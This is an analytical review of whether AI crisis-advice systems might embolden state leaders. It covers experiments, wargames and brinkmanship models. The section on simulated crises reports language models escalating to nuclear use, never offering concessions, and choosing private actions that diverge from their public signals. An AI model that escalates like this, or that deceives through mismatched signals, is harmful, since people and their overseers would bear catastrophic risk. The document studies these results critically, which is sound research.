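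Officers may be less impressed by AI than the public is. *What is Human in Judgment* compared 236 cadets at West Point, the US military academy, with 702 university-educated people of similar age from nine countries. Members of the public who thought AI more accurate than humans outnumbered those who disagreed by 27 percentage points, while among the cadets those who disagreed were ahead by 7 points. The public answered in 2022 and the cadets in 2025, so some of the difference may reflect the date. If the cadets stay this sceptical as officers, a leader who gets AI forecasts from them may also hear about the forecasts' weaknesses.

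### Gambling with a warning system

In *The Impact of Automation on Risk-Taking*, Chen and Zhang (2025) used a version of the balloon game from the helmet experiment, but with small sums of real money. In one experiment, students either pumped the balloon themselves or watched a computer pump it until they told it to stop. In another, the computer did all the pumping and sometimes flashed a warning when the balloon was about half full. Before each balloon, the students saw how likely a warning was.

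| What varied | Condition | Average pumps on balloons that did not burst |
|---|---|---|
| Who pumped (55 students) | the student | 17.0 |
| | the computer | 14.8 |
| Chance of a warning (51 students) | 20% | 32.5 |
| | 50% | 34.6 |
| | 80% | 37.4 |

The students inflated the balloon 15% further when warnings were most reliable than when they were least reliable. This fits risk compensation, but it could also mean that the students used the information well. A warning at the 20th pump meant that the balloon would burst between about the 36th and the 44th. A student who had worked this out could stop in time on a weak balloon and keep going on a strong one. The average would then rise even if the student was no more willing to risk a burst.

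The number of bursts is therefore more revealing. Chen and Zhang report no significant change, but they don't give the figures, so it may have risen or fallen modestly. By using the warnings carefully, students could have earned more money and also burst fewer balloons, but they seem to have benefited mainly by earning more. A leader who did the same would win more concessions without making war any less likely.

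Researchers can't calculate an offset from this experiment, because the engineering effect assumes unchanged behaviour and a warning works only if people change their behaviour in response. The same problem would arise with any AI crisis system that only gives advice. To calculate an offset, researchers would have to compare the leader with someone who followed the advice but wanted no more from the rival than before.

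The other result in the table is that the students were more cautious when the computer did the pumping, stopping it about 13% sooner than they stopped themselves. Chen and Zhang attribute this to people taking less risk when they feel less in control. A further experiment with 43 students supports that explanation, though the differences were small. But the computer added a pump every 0.3 seconds, so the students may also have stopped early because they feared reacting too late. If either explanation applies to governments, a leader might be more careful with a system that acts for him than with one that only advises him.

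This is weak evidence about heads of government, because the students were playing for small sums and had no opponent. They could also learn over dozens of balloons how far to trust the warnings, while a leader might face only one serious crisis in office.

### Taking advice is not the same as taking risks

Most other experiments measure whether people accept AI advice. The West Point cadets and the public had to decide whether an aircraft belonged to their own side or the enemy, and could change their answer after hearing from an AI or a human analyst. The cadets changed their answers roughly 40% less often than the public. They were nearly twice as likely to change them when told that the adviser had been extensively tested (8.5%, against 4.6%), but whether the adviser was an AI or a human made little difference to them.

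*What is Human in Judgment* takes this as a sign that cadets trust AI more appropriately. Some of the difference may come from skill, because people who already know the answer have less reason to change it. The cadets had identified 77% of the practice aircraft correctly, while the public identified 52%, barely better than guessing.

Australian researchers Boshuijzen-van Burken, Baker and colleagues also found little sign that cadets defer to AI. In *The Influence of Vision AI on Ethical Decision-Making in Military Contexts*, they showed 54 cadets video clips of people carrying guns, cameras or phones, and asked them to shoot only if the person was a threat. Some clips had labels like those an AI system would add, and some of the labels were wrong. The labels had no significant effect on whether the cadets decided correctly, either in this round or in a second one with blurred clips. The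 second round had only 27 cadets, however, and could have missed a fairly large effect.

Like an inattentive driver, a cadet who follows a wrong label has relied too much on the system without choosing to take more risk. A leader could do the reverse by checking every forecast carefully and then acting more boldly on a good one.

People can also prefer AI advice without acting on it. *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (2026) reports an experiment with 572 people, some of whom had to decide how much of a possible £97 lottery prize to give to a malaria charity. Before deciding, they talked it over with ChatGPT-5.5, another person or nobody. Participants preferred the AI's advice, but neither kind of advice changed how they divided the money. A survey showing that officials trust AI would therefore be weak evidence that they will take more risks.

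AI advice can make people too ready to give an answer. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026) found this even when the advice was wrong. Paying people for accuracy made them more likely to override the AI, and they got more answers right, but they still admitted ignorance less often than people without AI advice. In a crisis, a leader who is reluctant to say "I don't know" may act when they ought to wait. AI advice could plausibly make leaders bolder in this way, although the experiment didn't involve danger.

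Wargames with experienced players would be a better test, but the ones so far have not varied the players' own AI. In 2023 CSIS's *Algorithmic Stability* put 29 people with at least ten years' experience in national security through a crisis between two nuclear powers. It randomly varied what they knew about the rival's AI and found no significant difference in their first responses, though a group that small could show only a large effect. The National Security Institute's *Playing the Adversary* (2026) describes a game for NATO defence attachés in which AI played the opponent.

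Rautenbach (2025), in *Play to prevent*, called for repeated wargames that vary whether players have AI decision support, and wrote that much of what people "know" on the subject rests on theory and historical analogy. To test for risk compensation, these games would also have to vary how well players believed the AI could contain a crisis. They would have to start before any crisis, so that researchers could record the disputes players chose to enter as well as the threats they made and the force they used.

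### How language models behave in simulated crises

A leader's trust would do less harm if the system made war less likely, but recent tests give reasons to doubt that ordinary language models would. In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had three models lead rival nuclear powers through 21 games. Each turn, a model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's next move, and chose a public signal and a private action, which did not have to match.

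| Model | Games in which it reached at least tactical nuclear use | At least a threat of strategic nuclear attack | All-out nuclear war |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 86% | 64% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 79% | 29% | 7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 64% | 36% | 14% |

To imitate accidents, the game sometimes replaced a chosen action with a more violent one, and this caused both of GPT-5.2's all-out wars. But the actions GPT-5.2 had chosen were already extreme. No model ever chose any of the eight available concessions, which ranged from a minor one to complete surrender. The mildest action any model took was to return to the starting position, which made up about 7% of choices.

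GPT-5.2 reached the level of tactical nuclear use in 17% of games without a deadline and in every game with one. Its opponents did not predict this change. On the last turn of one game, Gemini predicted a conventional attack, citing GPT-5.2's habit of doing less than it threatened, but GPT-5.2 chose a large nuclear attack. The models' forecasts were generally accurate in games without deadlines, so a leader could have learned to trust them in quiet periods and then received a badly wrong one under a deadline, when accuracy mattered most.

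Jensen and colleagues asked models single questions instead of running long games, and found that the models chose nuclear weapons much less often. Their test, by CSIS and the company Scale AI, put 76 escalation scenarios to eight models: Claude Sonnet 4.5, DeepSeek-V3.2, ERNIE 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro, GLM-4.7, GPT-5.2, Llama 4 Maverick and Qwen3. Every model recommended using a nuclear weapon in fewer than 2% of its answers, and Claude never did. Threats were more common, and the share of answers that threatened or used nuclear force ranged from 8% for ERNIE to 23% for GLM.

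The contrast is striking because both studies tested GPT-5.2. Part of the difference comes from the number of turns. Payne's games lasted about 16 turns on average, and a model with a 2% chance of using a nuclear weapon on each turn would do so at least once in about 28% of games of that length. The rest probably comes from how the games developed, since a model that gives a moderate answer to one question may behave quite differently after ten turns of threats with a deadline approaching.

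The answers were also unstable. Jensen and colleagues asked every question five times, and all five answers agreed for only 43% of the escalation prompts. For 24%, the same model sometimes chose a nuclear option and sometimes didn't. An official who asked only once wouldn't see this disagreement. Asking several times would reveal it, but consistent answers aren't necessarily restrained. Gemini was the most consistent model and chose nuclear use most often.

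In *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate*, Panda and Reddie (2026) object that games between AI models provide data on AI models, not on human decisions. They find the escalation unsurprising, because the models learned from books and articles that contain a lot about threats and resolve but little about how to back down or accept defeat. This is a reasonable guess, but League and Dawson (2026) ran their own border-crisis game with AI players and argue in *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?* that nobody yet knows the cause. The rules may have contributed in Payne's games. Every game ended with a winner, so any concession may have looked like a step towards losing.

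The studies also did not compare the models with people. Jensen and colleagues did not ask experts the same questions, so we can't tell from a rate of 8% or 23% whether the models are more aggressive than the people they would advise. Both studies tested general-purpose models, some of which have since been replaced, and a government could give its own system different instructions and better information. The results give good reason not to assume that a model will be restrained, but they do not measure how much a purpose-built adviser would change the risk of war.

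### How AI could make leaders more careful

An accurate AI system could restrain a leader who underestimates the danger, but it could also embolden one who overestimates it. In the model from *Notes on risk compensation*, correcting a leader who thought his protection was 4 when it was only 2 would raise his chance of avoiding catastrophe from 22% to 61%. Correcting a leader who thought it was 2 when it was really 4 would lower his chance from 78% to 47%. The leaders most likely to start a war may well be the overconfident ones, whom accurate information could restrain.

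Some people also become warier of AI as the stakes rise. A study quoted in Schneier on Security's *AI for Military Support* (2026) found strong evidence of distrust in military AI recommendations, especially when an attack might cause high collateral damage. If leaders share this distrust, AI would give them little sense of protection in the gravest crises, and so little reason to become bolder. The study also found that explanations reduced the distrust and led people to evaluate the recommendations more thoughtfully. Explanations might therefore help leaders catch bad forecasts and act more confidently on good ones.

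AI could slow a crisis down if officials used it to find alternatives or check an alarming report. But *Devil on the Shoulder* (2026), a conference paper, argues that AI support may push nuclear decision-makers towards aggression by speeding up decisions and making an uncertain situation look certain. Its argument rests on theories of decision-making and on reported uses of AI to choose targets in Gaza and Ukraine. Choosing targets is quite different from deciding, as a president, whether to threaten a rival.

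Too little trust can also be deadly. In 1988 the American warship *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner. According to *What is Human in Judgment*, the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected what it showed.

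## Where does the comparison between drivers and state leaders fail?

Most of the differences between a driver and a head of government affect how strongly each would respond to feeling safer. A leader who faces a rival can also use danger to frighten the other side into giving way, whereas danger is of no use to a driver.

### Who gets hurt

A driver who speeds up risks his own body. A leader who starts a confrontation mostly risks other people's lives, though he may also lose office. A formula from Powell (2003), in *Nuclear Deterrence Theory, Nuclear Proliferation, and National Missile Defense*, helps to show why this matters. Powell defines a state's resolve as the greatest risk of a nuclear strike it would accept in order to prevail:

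resolve = (value of winning + cost of backing down) / (value of winning + cost of disaster)

Suppose a leader values winning at 10, backing down at -10 and a disaster at -190. He would accept a risk of disaster of up to 20/200, or 10%. If he cares so little about other people's deaths that he values a disaster at only -95, he would accept up to 19%.

A leader who takes more risk because other people bear the losses is showing moral hazard. That doesn't tell us how much more risk he would take if an AI crisis system made him feel protected, which depends on whose losses the system prevents. If it spared only foreign civilians he doesn't care about, he would have no new reason to take risks. But a system that keeps a failed raid small enough for him to survive politically could make him much bolder, even if it saves few lives. A leader could therefore compensate either less or more than a driver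 does.

The contrast with drivers is weaker in a nuclear crisis, where leaders are in danger themselves. Gentzel points out in a CSIS article that American and Soviet leaders feared missiles that could kill them with very little warning, first during the Cuban missile crisis and again in the years before the two countries agreed to ban intermediate-range missiles. Even a leader who doesn't care about foreign civilians may worry about economic damage and pressure from other governments.

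### Leaders who face a loss

Hedlund's third condition for compensation is that people have a reason to change their behaviour. A driver usually gains a few minutes by speeding, whereas a leader may gain territory by taking a risk, or avoid a humiliation that would end his career.

According to Gentzel, leaders who expect a loss are much more likely to escalate, start wars and gamble on recovering what they have lost. He bases this on prospect theory, which holds that people avoid risk when they stand to gain but seek it when they face a loss. In Powell's formula, expecting a loss increases the harm a leader suffers by backing down. If that harm rises from 10 to 50, the leader in the example would accept a 30% risk of disaster instead of 10%.

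Suppose this leader then gets a system that halves the harm a disaster would do. The risk he accepts would rise from 30% to 57%, an increase of 27 percentage points. The risk the calmer leader accepts would rise from 10% to 19%, an increase of only 9 points. A system that makes disasters less harmful should therefore add more danger when a desperate leader has it.

Protection that makes a disaster less likely may make a leader's gamble safer if he would gamble with or without it, because he can't become much bolder. Trammell's model gives this result for a leader who thinks backing down would be worse than catastrophe.

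Feeling safe can also remove a leader's reason for taking risks. Gentzel argues that a government is less likely to escalate if it is confident that leaving things as they are won't harm it much. An AI crisis system that showed a frightened leader that his rival was not preparing an attack could stop him from striking first. A safer car doesn't remove a driver's reason for speeding, such as being late for work. Among leaders who act out of fear, compensation could be smaller than on the road, or even negative.

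### Too few crises to learn from

A leader may face only one or two serious crises in office, so he will probably take longer to trust a new system than the Munich taxi drivers, who used their brakes all day. Once he trusts it, he will have little chance to find out if he was wrong to do so.

A leader learns very little from a peaceful outcome. Suppose each confrontation has a 4% chance of ending in war and the AI crisis system does nothing to change it. There is still an 82% chance that five confrontations will pass without a war, leaving the system with a perfect record. The leader might credit the system when the rival was bluffing or both sides were lucky, and his trust in it could keep growing even though he is no better protected.

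Past crises are also an unrepresentative sample, because governments choose whether to enter most of them. Glaser's *Revisiting the Effectiveness of Nuclear Compellent Threats* examines every case since 1945 in which one state used nuclear threats to force another to act. When both states had the chance to stay out, those that went ahead were well matched in commitment and capability, and nobody could have predicted the outcome from what was known beforehand. If that is right, AI forecasts will be least useful in the crises where leaders most want them.

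The best reply is that governments can learn even when individual leaders don't. Officials keep records, run exercises and study other countries' crises. But some of that learning has come from near-disasters. Powell cites the political scientist Richard Betts, who argued that the superpowers worked out the limits of provocation only through the crises over Berlin and Cuba. The Cold War looks reassuringly stable to people who think mainly of the years after those crises. Two states with new AI crisis systems might have to learn the limits of those systems through crises too.

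### Advisers, institutions and freedom to act

A driver can speed up without asking anyone, but a leader usually needs other people to analyse the situation, approve the plan and carry it out. Any of them who distrusts the AI crisis system can object, which should make risk compensation weaker than if the leader acted alone.

Advisers can also make a leader too confident. Suppose the defence minister and the intelligence chief both tell him that the rival will back down, and the system forecasts the same. He may think he has three independent assessments when both officials got their view from the system's forecast. An official who already wanted a confrontation can quote the forecast as support. Gentzel adds that leaders can fail to take in clear and easily available analysis when they don't want to believe it. Such a leader might accept the system's reassuring forecasts and ignore its warnings.

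Hedlund's last condition is that people are free to change their behaviour. Democratic institutions may limit a leader's freedom to start a confrontation but make it harder for him to leave one, because backing down does more political damage to leaders of democracies than to other leaders, as Gentzel notes. An AI crisis system might therefore have little effect on how many confrontations a democracy enters but a larger effect on how hard its leader presses once he is in one.

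A leader also does not fully control the people below him. During the Cuban missile crisis, Soviet forces shot down an American U-2 spy plane over Cuba without Moscow's permission. A system that made Khrushchev more careful might not have restrained the officers who fired the missile. Officers may also take risks they would otherwise have avoided, because they expect the system to calm things down afterwards.

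How well institutions restrain a leader also depends on the design of the system. *A Stable Nuclear Future?* (2019) argues that good automation could reduce accidents and give nuclear decision-makers more time, while bad automation could make warning and command systems harder for their users to understand. Institutions would restrain a leader more if he had time to consult more people, and less if nobody understood the system well enough to challenge it. Overall, they make a leader's risk compensation less predictable than a driver's, and I see no good reason to assume that they always weaken it.

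### Danger as a way of bargaining

The economist Thomas Schelling tried to explain how two states that could destroy each other could still put pressure on each other. Neither can believably threaten to start a nuclear war on purpose, because it would be destroyed too. But either can do something that might start a war by accident, such as sending warships to stop the other side's vessels. Schelling called this "the threat that leaves something to chance". Each side can keep raising the danger until one of them finds it unbearable and gives in.

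Thomas Schelling compared two states in a crisis to mountaineers chained together near the edge of a cliff. Neither can credibly threaten to push the other off, since both would fall. But one can step closer to the edge or dance on loose gravel, and the other may give in to make him stop.

Now suppose someone puts a railing along the cliff. A step towards the edge no longer frightens anyone, so a climber who still wants to cause fear has to go closer or climb over the railing. Similarly, an AI crisis system that makes accidents less likely could make a naval blockade less frightening, so a leader who wanted to scare his rival might have to keep the blockade going for longer or add something more dangerous.

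Leaders who bargain by raising the danger need some of it to remain. This gives them a reason to compensate that drivers don't have, since a driver would be happy to go fast with no danger at all.

Historical research on leaders gives this theory some support. Powell quotes the historian Marc Trachtenberg, who concluded that leading officials in the Cuban missile crisis believed nuclear war could come without either side making a calculated decision to start it. They were willing to accept some risk of war, and they consciously used that risk to influence the Soviet Union. Dixit, McAdams and Skeath (2023), in *We haven’t got but one more day*, model the same crisis as a game of chicken that unfolds over time, in which both sides can use brinkmanship.

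Powell stresses that leaders may be very reluctant to raise the danger and do so only because they are even more reluctant to back down. In one of his examples, a state that would accept a 10% risk to be certain of victory runs a risk of about 1.5%, because holding out for longer doesn't guarantee that the rival will quit.

The theory may also give chance too large a role. *Wars Are Not Accidents*, from the MIT Center for International Studies, argues that truly inadvertent wars are rare and that few wars have begun without policymakers' authorisation. In *The Psychology of Nuclear Brinkmanship*, Pauly and McDermott object that an accident doesn't start a nuclear war by itself. During the Cuban crisis, an American pilot strayed into Soviet airspace and several missile warnings proved false, but leaders still had to decide how to respond.

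Pauly and McDermott think much of the chance of war comes from the leaders themselves, who may act out of anger, fear or a desire for revenge. Each side worries that the other's leader will do something irrational, and this worry makes the threats effective. An AI adviser that helped a leader keep calm after an accident would make war less likely. But a rival who knew about the adviser would also be less afraid of the leader, who might then take bigger risks to be taken seriously.

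### Is the risk of escalation independent of technology?

Gentzel responds to pessimists who rely on the claim that the risk of inadvertent escalation is "independent of position, posture, command, control, and technology". If they are right, leaders always cancel the benefit of an AI crisis system that makes accidents less likely.

The claim probably comes from a 1986 paper by the economist Barry Nalebuff, which Powell summarises. In Nalebuff's model, the danger grows as long as a crisis lasts, and each state decides when to give up. Suppose the danger grows by one percentage point a day and the less determined state will tolerate 5%. It gives up after five days. If an AI crisis system halves the rate to half a point a day, the same state holds out for ten days, and the total risk is still 5%.

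The offset is 100%, the same as in risk homeostasis, but for a different reason. Leaders in the model are trying to outlast a rival, not to keep risk at a fixed level. They care about how much danger each side will put up with rather than how many days the crisis lasts. The model predicts longer crises but not more of them, since the system doesn't improve anyone's chance of winning and so gives leaders no reason to start more.

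The result depends on several assumptions, and changing them changes the offset:

- **Waiting costs nothing except danger.** In reality, keeping an army mobilised is expensive. If the cost made the state give up after eight days instead of ten, the total risk would be 4%. The system should have cut it from 5% to 2.5%, so the offset would be 60%.
- **The danger can keep growing.** If the system stopped it from ever passing 2%, a state that tolerates 5% would have no way to use up the difference.
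- **Leaders know how fast the danger is growing.** If they believe the system has halved the rate when it has done nothing, they hold out for ten days and run a risk of about 10% instead of 5%.
- **Leaders can stop at any time.** Danger that arrives all at once, or after fighting has become hard to stop, leaves them no chance to adjust.

Nobody can test the claim by counting nuclear wars, because no two nuclear states have fought one. But a model that drops the last assumption gives a very different answer. Schram (2025), in *Conflicts that Leave Something to Chance*, studies conventional wars that could turn nuclear by accident. Once such a war starts in his model, neither side can choose when to end it. The chance that it turns nuclear is

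*n* / (*n* + *α* / (*p*(1 − *p*)))

Here *p* is the defender's chance of winning a conventional war, *α* sets how quickly such wars tend to end, and *n* is the danger of nuclear escalation at any moment. That danger is higher when either side is prone to accidents or has automated more of its launch decisions.

With *α* at 1 and *n* at 0.4, the chance of nuclear war is about 9% if the two sides are evenly matched. Better technology that halves *n* cuts it to about 5%. If the defender instead has a 90% chance of winning, the war tends to end sooner, and the chance of nuclear war is about 3.5% even without the better technology.

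Schram's assumption is also unrealistic, since leaders do sometimes stop wars, and he says future research should relax it. Nalebuff's model better describes a standoff that either side can leave on any day, while Schram's better describes a war that has become hard to stop. Even in Schram's model, leaders adjust their behavior before the fighting starts. He suggests that fear of nuclear escalation can push states to end a conflict quickly with overwhelming force, as the Soviet Union did in Hungary in 1956. A leader who trusted an AI crisis system to prevent escalation would have less reason to hurry, and a longer war would allow more time for accidents.

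A policy brief from Harvard's Belfer Center warns that the United States, China and Russia use some of the same command and communication equipment for both nuclear and conventional operations. One side might attack that equipment to win a conventional war and accidentally provoke a nuclear response. Using separate equipment for each kind of operation would reduce this danger, and leaders seem unlikely to cancel the whole benefit just by waiting longer to back down.

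*Emerging Risks and Declining Norms in the Age of Technological Innovation* sensibly argues that politics would almost certainly be the main reason two nuclear states came close to war, but that technology and military doctrine could be pivotal in escalating a conflict once it had begun. The claim that technology makes no difference is therefore too strong, although Nalebuff's model is a good warning that a slower crisis may not be safer.

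### When the protection softens the disaster

Nalebuff's result also doesn't apply to technology that makes a disaster less damaging. Powell adds missile defence to his own model of brinkmanship by reducing the damage from an attack. For the leader who started with a resolve of 10%, a defence that halves the damage raises that resolve to 19%, and one that prevents nine-tenths of the damage raises it to 69%.

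In Powell's examples, as the defence improves, the United States becomes more willing to intervene against a small nuclear state and presses harder, while its opponent becomes more likely to back down. But it also becomes less clear which side is more determined, and the chance of a nuclear attack rises. The defence has to be almost perfect before that chance falls below its original level. Even the chance that a weapon gets through and hits the United States rises at first.

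Powell emphasises that the Americans in the model accept more danger because they expect to win more often, not because they are overconfident. They know exactly how good the defence is. The numbers are illustrative, and Powell did not test the model on real governments.

His result is the opposite of the usual pattern on the roads, where drivers seem to respond more to better brakes than to devices that make a crash less harmful. In these models of brinkmanship, protection that slows the growth of danger leaves the total risk unchanged, while protection that makes the disaster less severe can increase it. The evidence on seat belts is mildly reassuring about systems that only limit damage, but it may therefore not apply to states that are bargaining with each other.

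### A rival who reacts

An AI crisis system that makes war less likely protects the rival too, because both sides share the danger. If the rival knows this, he can also press harder, whereas a driver's seat belt doesn't make other drivers more aggressive. Each leader might take only slightly more risk than before, and the crisis could still become much more dangerous.

The rival may also learn to exploit the system. Gentzel warns that a clear red line can encourage an adversary to go right up to it. If the rival discovers that the system recommends concessions once the chance of war reaches 3%, he has a good reason to raise the risk to 3%. He might instead fear that the system has made its owner reckless, and prepare to strike first.

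If Powell's model is right, AI systems that accurately judged each state's determination could prevent crises altogether. In the model, crises happen only when the two states are unsure which of them is more determined. If both know, the less determined state gives way at once, because holding out would only mean running a risk and then losing. But the two states' systems would have to agree, because if each leader's system rated him the more determined one, both would press on. An article in War on the Rocks is pessimistic, arguing that faster decisions, disinformation and vulnerable networks will bring more chance into crises.

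The effect of a system should also depend on the kind of crisis. *How to Think About Nuclear Crises* (2019) sorts crises between nuclear states by whether leaders can control escalation and whether either side has a strong reason to use nuclear weapons first.

| Type of crisis | Can leaders control escalation? | Reason to use nuclear weapons first? | Risk of nuclear use | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
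| Stability-instability | yes | no | lowest | China and India at Doklam, 2017 |
| Staircase | yes | yes | moderate, by deliberate choice | India and Pakistan at Kargil, 1999 |
| Brinkmanship | no | no | moderate, through loss of control | Cuba, 1962 |
| Firestorm | no | yes | highest | a possible crisis between the United States and North Korea |

A successful AI crisis system would give leaders more control, so a crisis like the one over Cuba would become more like the one at Doklam. *How to Think About Nuclear Crises* predicts that leaders will enter crises like Doklam more readily, even over fairly unimportant issues, because the risk of nuclear war is low. This prediction is very close to the claim that AI would embolden leaders, but it is not a finding.

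Control also doesn't guarantee restraint, because in a staircase crisis leaders can reach nuclear war through a series of deliberate decisions. And they may misjudge what kind of crisis they are in. *How to Think About Nuclear Crises* suggests that Pakistan might have been less willing to provoke the Kargil war if it had known that the outcome would depend mainly on conventional forces, where India was stronger.

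Statistical evidence on the prediction is mixed. Kroenig and Trager (2015), in *Nuclear Stability and Conventional Conflict*, found that conventional conflict was substantially more likely when the nuclear balance was more stable, but Bell and Miller found little sign that pairs of nuclear states fight more small conflicts.

Theory doesn't settle which conflicts would become more common either. In *Nuclear Brinkmanship, Limited War, and Military Power* (2015), Powell assumes that using more force makes a state stronger but also raises the risk of nuclear war. In his model, when force adds more risk, large conflicts become less likely and small ones more likely. An AI crisis system that made force less risky should therefore make large conflicts more likely and small ones less likely, so researchers who looked only for extra border skirmishes could miss the danger.

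Risk compensation is hard to predict when an opponent can react. On balance, it seems likely to be larger than it is on the roads, because each side can respond to the other's boldness as well as to its own protection.

### Ten confrontations or twenty-five

Accident rates on the roads average out over millions of trips, but a government enters only a few serious confrontations, and a single war may be catastrophic. If a government enters ten confrontations, each with an independent 4% chance of ending in war, the chance of at least one war is 1 − 0.96¹⁰, or about 34%. If an AI crisis system then halves the chance of war in each confrontation, the overall chance falls to about 18%, assuming the government still enters only ten.

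| Confrontations | Chance of war in each | Chance of at least one war |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 4% | 34% |
| 10 | 2% | 18% |
| 15 | 2% | 26% |
| 20 | 2% | 33% |
| 25 | 2% | 40% |

In the table, a government that enters the same ten confrontations as before, or a few more, becomes much safer with the system. It has to enter about 20 to cancel the benefit, and with 25 it is worse off than it was without the system. *Modelling risk responses* therefore goes too far in arguing that, if nuclear war could come only from deliberate risk-taking, making it less likely or less destructive would always increase the total risk because more aggressive moves would become worthwhile.

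With 15 confrontations, the offset is about half. A road safety official would be happy with a device that kept half its benefit, and a government with this system is also safer than it was without it. But the chance of war is about eight percentage points higher than it would be with the full benefit. If the war would kill ten million people, that is an average of 800,000 additional deaths. The government may also have given up other precautions because it was counting on the full benefit. Road safety officials can look at the death toll and change the rules if a new device disappoints, but leaders may not get a second chance after a nuclear war.

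The system might also reduce the danger by less than half. *A Model For The Probability Of Nuclear War* (Baum, de Neufville and Barrett) describes 14 ways in which a nuclear war could begin, including false alarms, deliberate first strikes and nuclear terrorism, and says that scholars have paid little attention to the overall probability. A system that prevents misunderstandings between leaders may do nothing to prevent many of these. If it cut the chance of war in each confrontation from 4% to 3%, the break-even point would be about 13 confrontations instead of 20. A government that wrongly believed the chance was 2% could easily pass that point while thinking it was still well below it.

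A government would be very slow to learn of this mistake from experience. If it faced ten confrontations in a decade, each with a 4% risk of war, it would have a 66% chance of avoiding war altogether. If it faced 25, each with a 2% risk, the chance would be 60%. The government could therefore learn almost nothing from a peaceful decade about which situation it was in. To distinguish a 4% risk from a 2% risk by the usual statistical standards, researchers would need about 1,100 confrontations of each kind. At ten a decade, one government would take more than a thousand years to accumulate that many of either kind.

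Researchers could detect a rise in the number of confrontations much sooner, since a jump from 10 to 25 in a decade is easy to notice. They would still have to rule out selection before attributing the rise to the system.
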